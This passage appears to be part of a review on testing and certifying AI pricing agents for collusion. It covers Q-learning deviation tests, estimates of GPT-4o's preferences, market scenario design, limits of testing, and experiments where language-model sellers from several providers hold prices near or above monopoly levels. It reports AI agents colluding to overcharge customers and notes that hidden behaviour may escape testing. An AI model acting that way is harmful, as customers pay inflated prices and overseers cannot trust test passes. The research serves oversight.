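For Harrington, collusion depends on reward and punishment. High prices alone are not enough, because they can have other causes. For example, firms might persuade a government to impose a minimum price. Customers would then pay more, but the firms would not be colluding to keep the price up.

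In the simulated market, even a brief punishment can outweigh the gain from undercutting. If two sellers are charging the monopoly price and one cuts its price to about $1.66, that seller earns roughly $41 in that period, about $7 more than it would have at the monopoly price, and the other earns $20. If both then charge the competitive price for one period, each earns $11.45 less than at the monopoly price.

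Harrington compares collusion to a contract that enforces itself. The penalty for undercutting has to be large enough to make it unprofitable, and each firm must have an interest in imposing it, or its rivals will not take the threat seriously. The penalty might be a permanent return to competitive prices or a short period of very low ones.

Calvano and colleagues adopted this definition because earlier simulations had shown that high prices can be misleading evidence of collusion. The computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had studied Q-learning programs that chose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, which raises prices, and the researchers called this collusion. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and were set to maximise only immediate profit. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for its earlier choices, so those programs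 had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

To rule out this explanation, Calvano and colleagues examined their programs' strategies as well as the prices. Pairs of programs competed in the two-seller market with prices between $1.43 and $1.97. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings and normally stopped a session when neither program's pricing rule had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings.

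The researchers then removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse choice of prices would explain. In separate runs, the programs kept their memory, but the researchers cut the weight on the next period's profit from 95 to 35 per cent, and the profit gain dropped from over 0.80 to 0.16. It rose a little when the weight fell further, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on how fast the programs learn. On the whole, prices were high when the programs could punish each other and gave enough weight to future profit for punishment to matter.

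The most direct evidence came from the deviation test. Once a pair of programs had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. Both programs then went back to following their learned rules. The rival retaliated for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of programs. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them, by an average of about 30 cents from a starting level of $1.775, to roughly the competitive price. In 98 per cent of pairs, both prices returned to their earlier level or repeating cycle, after 4.7 periods on average.

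They also calculated whether the cut had paid. On the scale of the market described here, it brought in an average of $3.50 in the first period and cost $20.80 in later ones, after discounting future profits. The program that made the cut ended up worse off in 92 per cent of pairs. At first sight, this is what Harrington's definition requires.

### Whether the pattern proves punishment

Several economists think that programs can produce high prices, and even this pattern of retaliation and return, without any punishment strategy. One explanation is that the programs explore too little. A Q-learning program tries prices at random at first and then experiments less and less. If it stops before it has properly tested a price cut, it may keep charging a high price because it never found a more profitable one.

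Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin reached a similar diagnosis in 2023. They also describe a study by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes of short-sighted programs that normally learned only about the prices they had charged. When the researchers let the programs update their estimates for other prices too, prices fell to the competitive level, which showed that the high prices had come from gaps in what the programs had learned.

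According to the same account, Arnoud den Boer and colleagues criticised the deviation test itself. They showed that a rival can cut its price, return to the old one and leave the first seller worse off even when neither program follows a reward and punishment strategy. They concluded that a full test would have to check every way one seller could deviate. This is possible with only two prices, but with 15 there are far too many combinations.

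In one of the tests that they added to those of the original study, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a trained program to raise its price to the monopoly level. Punishing this increase would do little to keep prices high, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price, to about $1.51 on average, and later returned to its old price. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same reaction to price increases.

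The structure of the learned rules explains why prices return. Each program's next price depends only on the last two prices, so the researchers could follow each pair from all 225 possible starting points. In 89 per cent of pairs, every starting point led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle. Such a pair will return to its old prices after any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly generated rules returned 70 per cent of the time, though they took about 14 periods on average, compared with about five for the trained pairs.

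Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether a more sophisticated deviation would be profitable. They held one program's rule fixed and calculated the most profitable long-run plan against it, which might involve several price cuts in a row. This plan earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the program's learned behaviour. For five further pairs, trained until their rules were stable as in the original study, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations, not because deviating would lose them money.

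These results weaken the deviation test as proof of collusion, but they do not show that retaliation is irrelevant. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso themselves found that a simple price cut is usually unprofitable, and they accept that a punishment strategy may legitimately react to price increases too. A seller would need to know its rival's whole pricing rule to find the best long-run plan, and real sellers would rarely have that information. The dispute is partly about how well informed a seller must be before its failure to undercut counts as a mistake.

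Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defend their interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They say their programs explore differently from those studied by Asker and colleagues, and maintain that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tests a newer learning method that can choose any price rather than one from a fixed list. Frick reports that in successful simulations these programs cooperated and used rewards and punishments to discourage deviations. So even if the critics are right about Q-learning, other programs may still learn to punish deviations.

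An examiner can improve the deviation test without settling this dispute. Forcing a price increase as well as a cut would show whether the agent treats them differently, and trying cuts of different sizes and lengths would show whether any are profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that their tests could apply to any pricing system that has stopped learning. A language model with fixed weights meets that condition, but its answers vary at random, so the examiner would have to repeat each test many times. The argument about returning to a single set of prices does not apply to a language model, which can take account of much more than one period of history.

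### What an agent appears to want

Both approaches so far judge an agent by what it does in a particular market. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose estimating its preferences as well, hoping to predict how it would behave in untested markets. They use games that economists have long used to study people, in which the players' choices determine their payoffs.

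Their main evidence comes from a 2025 study they conducted with Amit Dhanda. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, played three kinds of game. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-bookshop example. In the trust game, one player decides whether to rely on the other to return a favour, and in the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money that the other can reject. The researchers used six sets of payoffs for each game, repeated the 18 scenarios in 50 sessions, and recorded the model's choices and its predictions of the other player's choices.

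They then looked for the preferences that best explained the choices. One common formula, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt introduced, says that people value their own payoff but dislike inequality:

value = own payoff − envy × (amount by which the other is ahead) − guilt × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time. GPT-4o's estimated envy was 0.18, close to the human figure of 0.16, but its estimated guilt was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. The researchers also estimated the weight placed on what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which they call Kantian reasoning. This weight was 0.10 for people and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-4o.

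In the bookshop example, a shop that undercuts earns 6 while its rival earns 1. For someone with the human level of guilt, this is worth 6 − 0.24 × 5 = 4.8, more than the 4 from keeping the high price. With GPT-4o's level of guilt, it is worth only 6 − 0.67 × 5 = 2.65. Two shops with GPT-4o's level of guilt could therefore both keep the high price even if they competed only once, with no threat of punishment.

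This is only a rough illustration, since GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Chen and colleagues call such models "nice but naïve" because they cooperate readily but respond little to incentives. A formula based on payoffs may therefore predict their prices poorly, even if it summarises their average behaviour in the games.

The researchers trained two versions of the model on a few hundred artificial examples each, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to apply Kantian reasoning as well. They then placed these versions and the original in a pricing market. When the prompt told the agents not to undermine profits, the original model's prices drifted up to the monopoly level and sometimes above it, and the self-interested version settled at the monopoly price. The Kantian version resisted stable collusion, and when the prompt encouraged exploration, it moved towards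 competitive prices.

The result for the Kantian version is encouraging for customers but does not fit the theory. If each bookshop chooses the price that would be best if both charged it, both choose the high price, which earns them 4 each instead of 2. The Kantian formula should therefore make collusion more likely, unless the agent also counts the interests of customers. The training evidently affected pricing, but it may not have done so by changing the preference that the researchers had measured.

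Chen and colleagues say that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games used to estimate it. Their evidence that training carries over to other tasks is mixed. The Kantian version became much better at resisting attempts to make it ignore its safety rules, but it produced false statements as often as before.

Chen and colleagues propose that an accredited evaluator should estimate an agent's preferences, run it through approved simulations and report whether it meets a recognised standard. The evaluator would have controlled access to the model, so the firm would not need to publish its code or training data. For agents that set consumer prices, the researchers suggest that a regulator might choose competitive prices as the benchmark. The evaluator could then use the agent's estimated preferences to choose which markets to simulate, but the agent would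 pass or fail on its prices.

### An agent that charges a high price and never punishes

The choice of definition matters most for agents that overcharge without threatening anyone, such as an agent that always charges the monopoly price of $1.925, whatever its rival does.

The agent fails under the rule that Riemer and colleagues propose, because two copies of it earn $33.75 each, a profit gain of 1, and charge 45 cents above the competitive price. It passes under Harrington's definition, because if the examiner forces the rival to cut its price to $1.66, the agent keeps charging $1.925 and lets the rival take its customers. Harrington's ban for the two-price market would also allow the agent, since its price never depends on the rival's.

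One argument for letting this agent pass is that competition would remove the problem without legal intervention. Against a rival that undercuts it, the agent would earn its owner only about $20 a period, less than if both sellers competed, so the owner would probably replace it. Calvano and colleagues similarly expect firms to quickly abandon programs that are bad at maximising profit.

That defence fails if both sellers use the agent. Each then earns the full monopoly profit, so neither owner sees a problem, and customers pay the monopoly price for as long as nobody undercuts. The criticism of the deviation test makes this more worrying, because prices may stay high when agents never try profitable price cuts. If that is how pricing agents usually reach high prices, a rule based only on punishment would approve many of the most harmful agents.

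Failing the agent can also do harm. It may only have misjudged demand, and a strict rule could delay software that helps firms forecast sales or adjust to shortages. Harrington weighs such errors by dividing the chance that a rule prohibits a collusive program by the chance that it prohibits a competitive one. If a rule caught 90 of every 100 collusive programs and 5 of every 100 competitive ones, the ratio would be 18. Widening the prohibition catches more of both. Harrington tentatively expects that a good rule could catch few competitive programs, because a program can estimate demand and adjust to market conditions without influencing its rivals' future prices.

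The rule based on prices and profits is easier to justify for a certificate. Harrington was defining a legal offence, so a mistaken finding could lead to penalties for a firm. A firm whose agent fails a test before deployment can change the agent and try again, whereas a mistaken pass harms customers. His example of a government minimum price is also a weaker objection in a simulation, because the examiner knows whether the market has one. A regulator could require competitive pricing without claiming that every agent that fails has colluded.

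An agent can still pass a test of prices and profits even though it would support high prices in other circumstances. For example, an agent that follows the "match the rival" rule always copies its rival's previous price. Two copies of it that start near the competitive price stay there and pass, but they would also stay at the monopoly price if they started there. Starting some tests at a high price, as suggested earlier for GPT-5.4, would expose this agent, and so would a deviation test.

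The examiner must not mistake ordinary competition for punishment, because a competitive seller also responds to price cuts. When a rival drops from $1.925 to $1.66, the most profitable reply in that period is to charge about $1.56. The examiner can tell competition from punishment when the rival returns to $1.925. A seller interested only in immediate profit would then charge about $1.66 and take most of the customers, while the copying agent would return to $1.925.

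## Building representative market scenarios

An examiner who judges an agent by its prices has to build a market for it to compete in and work out the competitive price there. Most of the pricing experiments described so far use the same simple market with two sellers. An agent that competes in that market may overcharge in another, so the examiner has to decide which market features to vary and which combinations to test.

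### The standard demand formula

The formula given earlier for two sellers is an example of logit demand, which describes how customers choose among similar products. In its general form, the number of units that seller i sells is

q_i = β × e^((a_i − p_i/α)/μ) ÷ [ Σ_j e^((a_j − p_j/α)/μ) + e^(a_0/μ) ]

where Σ_j adds up the same term for every seller in the market. Riemer and colleagues use these settings, which mostly follow earlier studies:

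| Symbol | Usual value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | Cost of producing one unit |
| a_i | 2 | Quality of seller i's product; higher quality attracts more buyers at the same price |
| a_0 | 0 | Appeal of buying from nobody |
| μ | 0.25 | How different the products seem to buyers |
| β | 100 | Number of potential customers |
| α | 1 | Price scale; at 10, the same market has prices and costs ten times as high |

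The two benchmark prices follow from this formula. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each unit but loses some customers. At the competitive price, these effects cancel out for each seller separately:

competitive price − cost = μ ÷ (1 − the seller's own share of customers)

A monopolist who owned both shops would not mind customers moving from one to the other, and would lose only those who stopped buying altogether. The relevant share is therefore the combined one:

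monopoly price − cost = μ ÷ (1 − both sellers' combined share of customers)

At $1.473, each seller serves 47.1 per cent of customers, and 0.25 ÷ 0.529 = 0.473. At $1.925, the two sellers together serve 73 per cent, and 0.25 ÷ 0.27 is about 0.925.

The settings also determine how much the sellers can gain by colluding. If μ falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the products become much closer substitutes. The competitive price drops to about $1.10, but the monopoly price only to about $1.89. Perfect collusion multiplies each seller's profit by about eight, compared with one and a half at the usual setting. Undercutting also becomes more tempting, however. Testing only at 0.25 would therefore reveal little about an agent that will sell something like petrol, which is nearly the same at every station.

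### What changes when the market changes

The extreme case is a market with identical products where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. The competitive price there is close to cost. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first ran seven conventional learning programs against each other in such a market. One program, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it faced a copy of itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices.

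Language models did not reliably do the same. When they saw the full price history and set a new price every period, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, they kept prices high. The researchers then tried an arrangement that needed fewer model calls, in which each model received a summary of past results and acted only once every 25 or 50 periods. The model assigned a probability to each possible price, and a simple program used those probabilities to draw prices until the model's next turn. When two agents both worked this way, their prices moved towards competitive levels.

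The arrangements differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters most. Even so, it shows that a test should give an agent the same data as the firm will, in the same form and at the same frequency. Bichler and colleagues likewise conclude that an audit has to cover more than the prompt and the model.

The number of sellers is another feature to vary, because collusion is usually harder to sustain among more firms. But adding a third seller to the standard market also changes the benchmarks, lowering the competitive price to about $1.37 and raising the monopoly price to $2.00. Riemer and colleagues tried to keep both benchmarks close to their two-seller values by raising the quality of each product to 3 and μ to 0.315.

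| Instruction to all agents | Two sellers: average price | Two sellers: profit gain | Three sellers: average price | Three sellers: profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.442 | $1.551 | 0.154 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | $1.660 | 0.323 | $1.684 | 0.418 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.782 | 0.611 | $1.832 | 0.642 |

The third seller made a large difference with the plain instruction, but the experiment detected no difference with the other two instructions. An examiner should therefore not assume that an agent is safe just because a market has three or more sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports an experiment with four sellers in which a single participant could determine the level of prices in the whole market.

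The three-seller profit gains are also somewhat uncertain. With the published settings, the formula gives a competitive price of $1.47, as intended, but a monopoly price of about $2.85 instead of $1.93. Either the experiment used other settings or the top of its profit scale is set incorrectly. Average prices are a safer comparison. With the plain instruction, three sellers charged about 8 cents more than the competitive price, and two sellers charged about 20 cents more.

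An agent might also price a $1 product differently from a $10 one in otherwise identical markets. Riemer and colleagues tested their steering vector with products that cost $3.20 and $10 to make. It still shifted profits at both scales, but at $10 its effect on prices was no longer statistically significant. They did not report how unsteered agents behaved at these scales.

For the $3.20 product, the listed competitive price is $3.69 and the listed monopoly price is $5.34. The formula implies $4.71 and $6.16, because every price should be 3.2 times as high as before. Measured against the listed prices, a perfectly competitive agent would appear to be more than 60 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A regulator would need someone independent to recalculate the benchmarks for every scenario before failing an agent on them.

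In all these markets, the agents set prices and then sell as much as customers want, which economists call Bertrand competition. Some firms instead have to decide how much to produce long before they sell it, and the price then depends on the total amount available. This is called Cournot competition. Riemer and colleagues chose price competition because in theory it is the more competitive of the two, so collusion there is more striking.

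A test of price competition can miss forms of collusion that appear when firms choose quantities. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), language models decided how much of several goods to produce, and they divided the market between them. An examiner who gave each agent only one product could not observe this division.

Unpredictable demand made little difference to collusion. Riemer and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each seller's demand in every period. The profit gain was 0.442 without these changes, 0.483 with changes of up to 15 per cent, 0.453 with up to 35 per cent and 0.461 with up to 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that random demand slightly increases collusion, but the differences are far smaller than the margins of error.

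The test also left out the main reason to expect noise to hinder collusion. If a seller cannot see its rival's price, it cannot tell whether sales fell because the rival undercut it or because fewer people were shopping. The agents in this experiment saw the rival's exact price every period, so noise could not hide a price cut. A more demanding scenario would combine random demand with hidden prices.

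The examiner also has to choose how long a test lasts. The language models in these experiments played for 300 periods, but many conventional programs need far longer. Bichler and colleagues found that markets in which programs learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to settle at competitive prices, so such programs would still be experimenting after 300.

The result also depends on which periods the examiner counts. Riemer and colleagues started their agents near the competitive price and averaged over the whole run, while Fish and colleagues used only the last 50 periods. If a price rose steadily from the competitive level to the monopoly level over 300 periods, averaging the whole run would put it halfway between the two, while averaging the last 50 periods would put it near the monopoly level. The later periods are a better guide to what customers would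 keep paying.

### An electricity market as a worked example

Even a few of these choices produce more combinations than an examiner can study closely. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) dealt with this in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* by running agents in 18 markets, screening the results and testing only the most informative suspicious cases. Their agents were programs that learned by trial and error, not language models, but the method could apply to both.

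Four power generators bid to supply electricity to a network with seven locations. In each round, the network operator accepts the cheapest combination of bids whose power the transmission lines can carry, and each location gets its own price. Each generator sees all these prices and its own output and profit, but not the other generators' bids.

The researchers created 18 markets from every combination of three features. Transmission capacity was either limited or unlimited. Demand was low, medium or high. The generators' costs were all €20 per megawatt-hour, ranged from €10 to €30, or ranged from €1 to €40. The agents trained for 100,000 rounds in each market, and the researchers screened the last 10,000.

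Their first screening measure was the price markup:

markup = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ competitive price

The competitive price here is what customers would pay if every generator bid its true cost. The researchers calculated the same figure for profits. They also measured how much prices varied, whether the generators' bids moved together, and how much each generator could gain by changing its bid once while the others kept theirs.

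The researchers favoured cases that met three requirements. Prices had to be stable enough for a disturbance to show up, the agents could not all be bidding the maximum allowed, and at least one generator had to be passing up a short-term gain. Three cases remained, all with limited transmission lines, and the researchers put each through three tests.

| Test | Expected sign of collusion | Two cases with low demand | Case with medium demand |
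|---|---|---|---|
| Force one generator to pursue immediate profit | The others cut their bids, then return to the old ones | Mostly yes; in one case, one of the three others hardly reacted | No |
| Retrain the agents with little memory and little concern for future profit | Bids fall | No consistent fall, but the retaliation disappeared | No clear change |
| Let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid | Profits rise at first, then fall below the original level | Broadly yes | No |

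Seredyński and Tsaousoglou concluded that the two low-demand cases were consistent with tacit collusion. They attributed the high prices in the third case to structural market power. When a line is full, cheaper electricity cannot reach the customers at the other end, so a local generator can charge more without cooperating with its rivals.

The evidence for collusion is weaker than it first appears. In both low-demand cases, the researchers counted the second test as supportive because retaliation disappeared, even though bids did not fall as they had predicted. But an agent with almost no memory can hardly retaliate for a rival's earlier action, so retaliation was almost certain to disappear. The evidence for collusion therefore comes mostly from the other two tests, and the high bids among short-sighted agents suggest that market power explains much of the price even in these cases.

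The method of narrowing down cases would still be useful for certification, but only for deciding where to investigate further. Certifiers who want to protect customers should check prices in all 18 markets. The researchers wanted to identify collusion, so they reasonably set aside markets where every agent bid the maximum, but those may be the worst markets for customers. Markups were generally highest where lines were limited, demand was high and costs were similar, and none of the three selected cases had that combination.

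The example also shows that making a market more realistic can make a competitive benchmark harder to calculate. In the two-seller market, the competitive price accounts for each seller's partial power over its own customers. The electricity study compares prices with costs instead, because finding every competitive equilibrium in a realistic network is impractical. Some of the measured markup would therefore exist even if no generator colluded, and an agent could fail because of its power station's location.

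### Auctions and financial trading

Riemer and colleagues want certification for agents that make any kind of market decision, but all their experiments involve sellers who set prices. Agents that bid in auctions or trade shares would need different simulations.

In many auctions the bidders are buyers, so collusion lowers the price. Suppose two agents bid for an item that is worth a random amount between $0 and $100 to each. Each knows only its own value, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In competition, each would bid half its value, and the item would sell for about $33 on average. Colluding agents could take turns winning with bids close to zero. One low bid isn't proof of collusion, since the item may be worth little to that bidder, so the examiner would have to run many auctions and look for a pattern in who wins. The examiner would also have to decide whether to tell bidders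 who won each auction, since knowing this makes it easier to take turns. Fish and colleagues report that their findings on language models extend to auctions, which is some reason to build such tests.

A simulated financial market would need traders with different information, news that changes what an asset is worth, and a record of current offers to buy and sell. Dealers earn money by buying at slightly lower prices than they sell at, and could collude by keeping that gap wide. But even competing dealers need a gap, partly to cover their losses to traders who know more than they do. The gap expected under competition would depend on how much the examiner assumes those traders know, which is much harder to determine than a product's cost.

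### Whether simulated markets predict real ones

Critics object that we may learn little about real markets from any of these simulations. Riemer and colleagues summarise the objection that pricing games leave out unequal costs, regulators, reputations and firms' internal constraints. An agent that repeatedly maximises profit in a small, closed market may be exploiting the structure of that game, and might not collude where competitors come and go or conditions change quickly.

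They give three replies. The first is that the objection would apply to any finding from a simulation. The second is that nobody can measure profit gain in a real market, because nobody knows the demand formula. Rejecting simulations would therefore mean giving up on oversight. The third is that real markets make collusion easier, through stable competitors, repeated contact and predictable demand.

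The last reply is the least convincing, because the simulated market already has nearly everything on that list. The same two sellers meet 300 times, demand follows a fixed formula, and each seller sees exactly what the other charges. Few real markets are this stable or transparent. Seasonal demand is the main item missing, and nobody has shown that adding it would raise agents' prices.

The other replies are partly right. Simulations allow measurements that are impossible elsewhere, but a critic can accept that an agent colluded in a simulation and still doubt that it would collude in a real shop. Simulations are also not the only source of evidence, since the study of German petrol stations estimated how pricing software affected margins without knowing the demand formula.

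The objection weakens a pass more than a failure. If an agent overcharges in a simple market, the examiner has at least seen it happen, and the firm can try to show that the agent does better in a more realistic one. A pass shows only that the agent competed under the tested conditions, and the experiments above show that results can change with the number of sellers or the form of the data. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of an agent's prices in simulation and after deployment, but none of these studies provides one.

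### What no set of scenarios can cover

Testing more scenarios would help, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Hartline, Long and Zhang (*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024) doubt that a regulator could test even a small portion of them, and add that the inputs after deployment may be very different from those the regulator expected.

The number of possible situations grows extremely fast as an agent sees more past prices. The programs in the study by Calvano and colleagues faced only 225 situations, so an examiner could check every one. The language models tested by Fish and colleagues saw up to 100 periods of prices. Even if each seller had only 15 prices to choose from, as in the Calvano study, there would be 225^100 possible histories, a number with 236 digits.

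Hartline and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". Testing therefore cannot support a certificate promising that an agent will never collude. It could support a more modest certificate stating that the agent rarely overcharged in a representative sample of markets.

Sampling works less well here than in most product testing because an agent's own prices become part of its later inputs. After months of responding to each other, two agents may reach a price history that is very rare in a random sample, and they may then stay there. Long simulations in which agents create their own price history are more likely to find such cases than single questions about randomly chosen histories. Partly for this reason, Hartline and colleagues prefer to test data from actual use. Deliberately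 hidden behaviour is a separate problem because a sample may never include the input that triggers it.

In *Controlling Algorithmic Collusion*, Gata (2019), an adviser at the Portuguese competition authority, argues that no program can decide correctly, for every set of pricing algorithms, whether a regulator should prohibit them.

His proof relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Some pricing programs collude and others don't, so the theorem applies to collusion.

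For any computer program, a developer could build a pricing agent that charges the competitive price while the program is running and the monopoly price once it finishes. To decide whether the agent will ever charge the monopoly price, the regulator would have to know whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can answer this for every program, so no general method can decide for every pricing agent whether it will ever charge the monopoly price.

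Gata applies the same reasoning to Harrington's ratio, which compares how often a rule catches collusive programs with how often it catches competitive ones. If no procedure can sort every possible program into these two groups, none can calculate the exact ratio for all of them.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program, and Gata notes that a regulator may still be able to decide about a particular one. An examiner can also easily determine whether an agent overcharges during a 300-period simulation by running the simulation. A regulator could estimate Harrington's ratio from a sample of the agents that firms use, without calculating it for every possible program.

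The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output can face only a finite number of situations. An examiner could in principle check them all, so the practical obstacle for these agents is the enormous number of situations, as Hartline and colleagues argue, rather than undecidability.

Gata accepts that regulators could test software routinely and tolerate some mistakes, but he worries that we have "little clue about the magnitude of such errors". A regulator could begin to estimate these errors by building agents it knows to be collusive or competitive and counting how many its scenarios misclassify. This would measure errors only for the kinds of agent it had thought to build.

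## Choosing the rivals an agent is tested against

The price in a market depends on every seller in it, so a test result describes all the agents in the test, not only the one being certified. For instance, the copying agent described earlier would pass against a rival that charges the competitive price and fail against one that charges the monopoly price, even though it follows the same rule in both tests.

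Riemer and colleagues want examiners to test each agent against copies of itself, policies known to collude, and policies known to compete. They don't say which policies to use, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Copies, colluders and competitors

Self-play, in which an agent faces copies of itself, shows what would happen if competing firms all bought the same agent. It also makes blame simple to assign, because only one agent is involved. But it provides little evidence of how an agent responds to a rival that behaves differently.

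Testing an agent against a colluding rival shows whether it will go along with a high price. Suppose the rival charges $1.925 until someone undercuts it, and $1.473 from then on. Over 300 periods, an agent that keeps the high price earns about $10,100. An agent that undercuts earns $41 once and $22.30 in every later period, or about $6,700 in total. An agent told to maximise long-run profit has good reason to collude, and an examiner who fails it for doing so is asking it to give up a third of its profit. That demand is defensible if the aim is to protect customers. It matters most where some sellers need no certificate, such as human managers, who may lawfully price this way.

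Competitive rivals are hard to choose because some that seem competitive reward an agent for raising its price. A rival that always charges the competitive price of $1.473 will expose an agent that overcharges regardless of what its rival does. But if the rival instead sets whichever price earns it the most immediate profit given the agent's last price, the agent can lead it to charge more. If the agent holds its price at about $1.63, the rival settles at about $1.54, and the agent earns $23.70 a period instead of $22.30. A patient agent would therefore price about 16 cents above the competitive level, even though neither seller punishes the other.

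Bichler and colleagues observed something similar in their market with identical products. Language models facing simple undercutting rules quickly set a high price for the rules to respond to. The models also earned more than conventional learning programs, partly because they adapted faster while those programs were still experimenting. Such profits come from a rival's mistakes, so an examiner who uses a half-trained program as the competitive rival cannot treat high profits as a sign of collusion.

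### Agents with different aims

Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices survive when the two sellers' agents differ. They mostly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger version of the model Riemer's team used. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, the weight to put on next period's profit relative to this period's. Patient agents had a factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents had 0. A run lasted up to 1,000 periods and ended early if the two prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods in a row.

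The researchers ran each pairing ten times, then repeated most pairings five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to check the results on a closed model. The table gives average prices. For comparison, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92.

| Pairing | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | $1.05 |
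| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters instead of 32 billion) | $1.78 | Not tested |

With the DeepSeek model, a patient agent priced 22 per cent above the competitive level against another patient agent but only 10 per cent above it against a short-sighted one. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and data weaken collusion. Some of the remaining markup may not have been collusion. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. A patient seller leading a rival that cares only about immediate profit would charge almost as much without colluding.

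The GPT-5-mini results support the conclusion less well than they seem to. Prices fell when the agents differed in patience, but they fell from far above the monopoly price to slightly above it, which made the firms better off. Two sellers charging $2.31 would each earn about $24 a period, little more than under competition, while two charging $2.00 would each earn about $33, almost the full monopoly profit.

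A difference in model size between the agents hardly lowered the price, though they took 458 periods on average to settle instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues say the larger model led by anchoring the price and the smaller one followed. But in the run they describe in detail, the smaller model charged more on average during the first 344 periods ($1.89 against $1.82), and the larger one later undercut it by about 5 cents. An examiner who looked only at the prices might well have taken the smaller model for the leader.

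The earlier 2 per cent figure for a patient agent facing a Q-learning program came from a program that had already finished learning. When the program was still learning, prices ended 8 per cent above the competitive level. These pairs never settled, so the researchers reported the lower of the two final prices instead of an average, which exaggerates the contrast with the other pairings.

### Four commercial models in one market

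Firms are more likely to buy different commercial models than to pair a language model with a Q-learning program. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee of Pusan National University tested different commercial models together, using the cheapest from each of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Lee set each model's reasoning to the lowest level available and told the models to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or undercutting.

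Each market had four sellers, with a competitive price of $1.33 and a monopoly price of $2.05. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each, and measured the last 50 periods. In the table, a model paired with itself ran all four sellers, and two different models ran two sellers each. The figures are average prices, with the profit gain in brackets.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
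|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | $2.29 (0.72) | $2.08 (0.92) | $1.82 (0.73) | $2.06 (0.35) |
| **Claude** | $2.08 (0.92) | $1.91 (0.79) | $1.56 (0.33) | $1.55 (−0.04) |
| **DeepSeek** | $1.82 (0.73) | $1.56 (0.33) | $1.51 (0.24) | $1.55 (−0.11) |
| **GPT** | $2.06 (0.35) | $1.55 (−0.04) | $1.55 (−0.11) | $2.62 (−0.15) |

If passing required a market price within 25 cents of the competitive price, Claude would fail against itself and Gemini but pass against DeepSeek and GPT. DeepSeek would pass against itself but fail against Gemini. A test based on self-play alone would therefore have certified DeepSeek, even though its sellers earned nearly the full monopoly profit alongside Gemini (a profit gain of 0.87).

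Lee attributes most of the pattern to the models' opening prices. Every Gemini seller began at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them, so the market stayed near the level it had reached. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price froze at the opening $3.00. Riemer and colleagues started their agents near the competitive price, and a certification test that did the same would miss this habit of opening high.

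GPT's low profit gains do not mean that it competed. In 14 of its 20 runs against copies of itself, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices or profits. The profit gain averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee suggests that mixtures with Gemini were more collusive than the separate models would lead one to expect, and that mixtures with Claude but not Gemini were less collusive than expected. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. On the study's main test, none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its component models after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT also changed direction between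 two consecutive days of testing.

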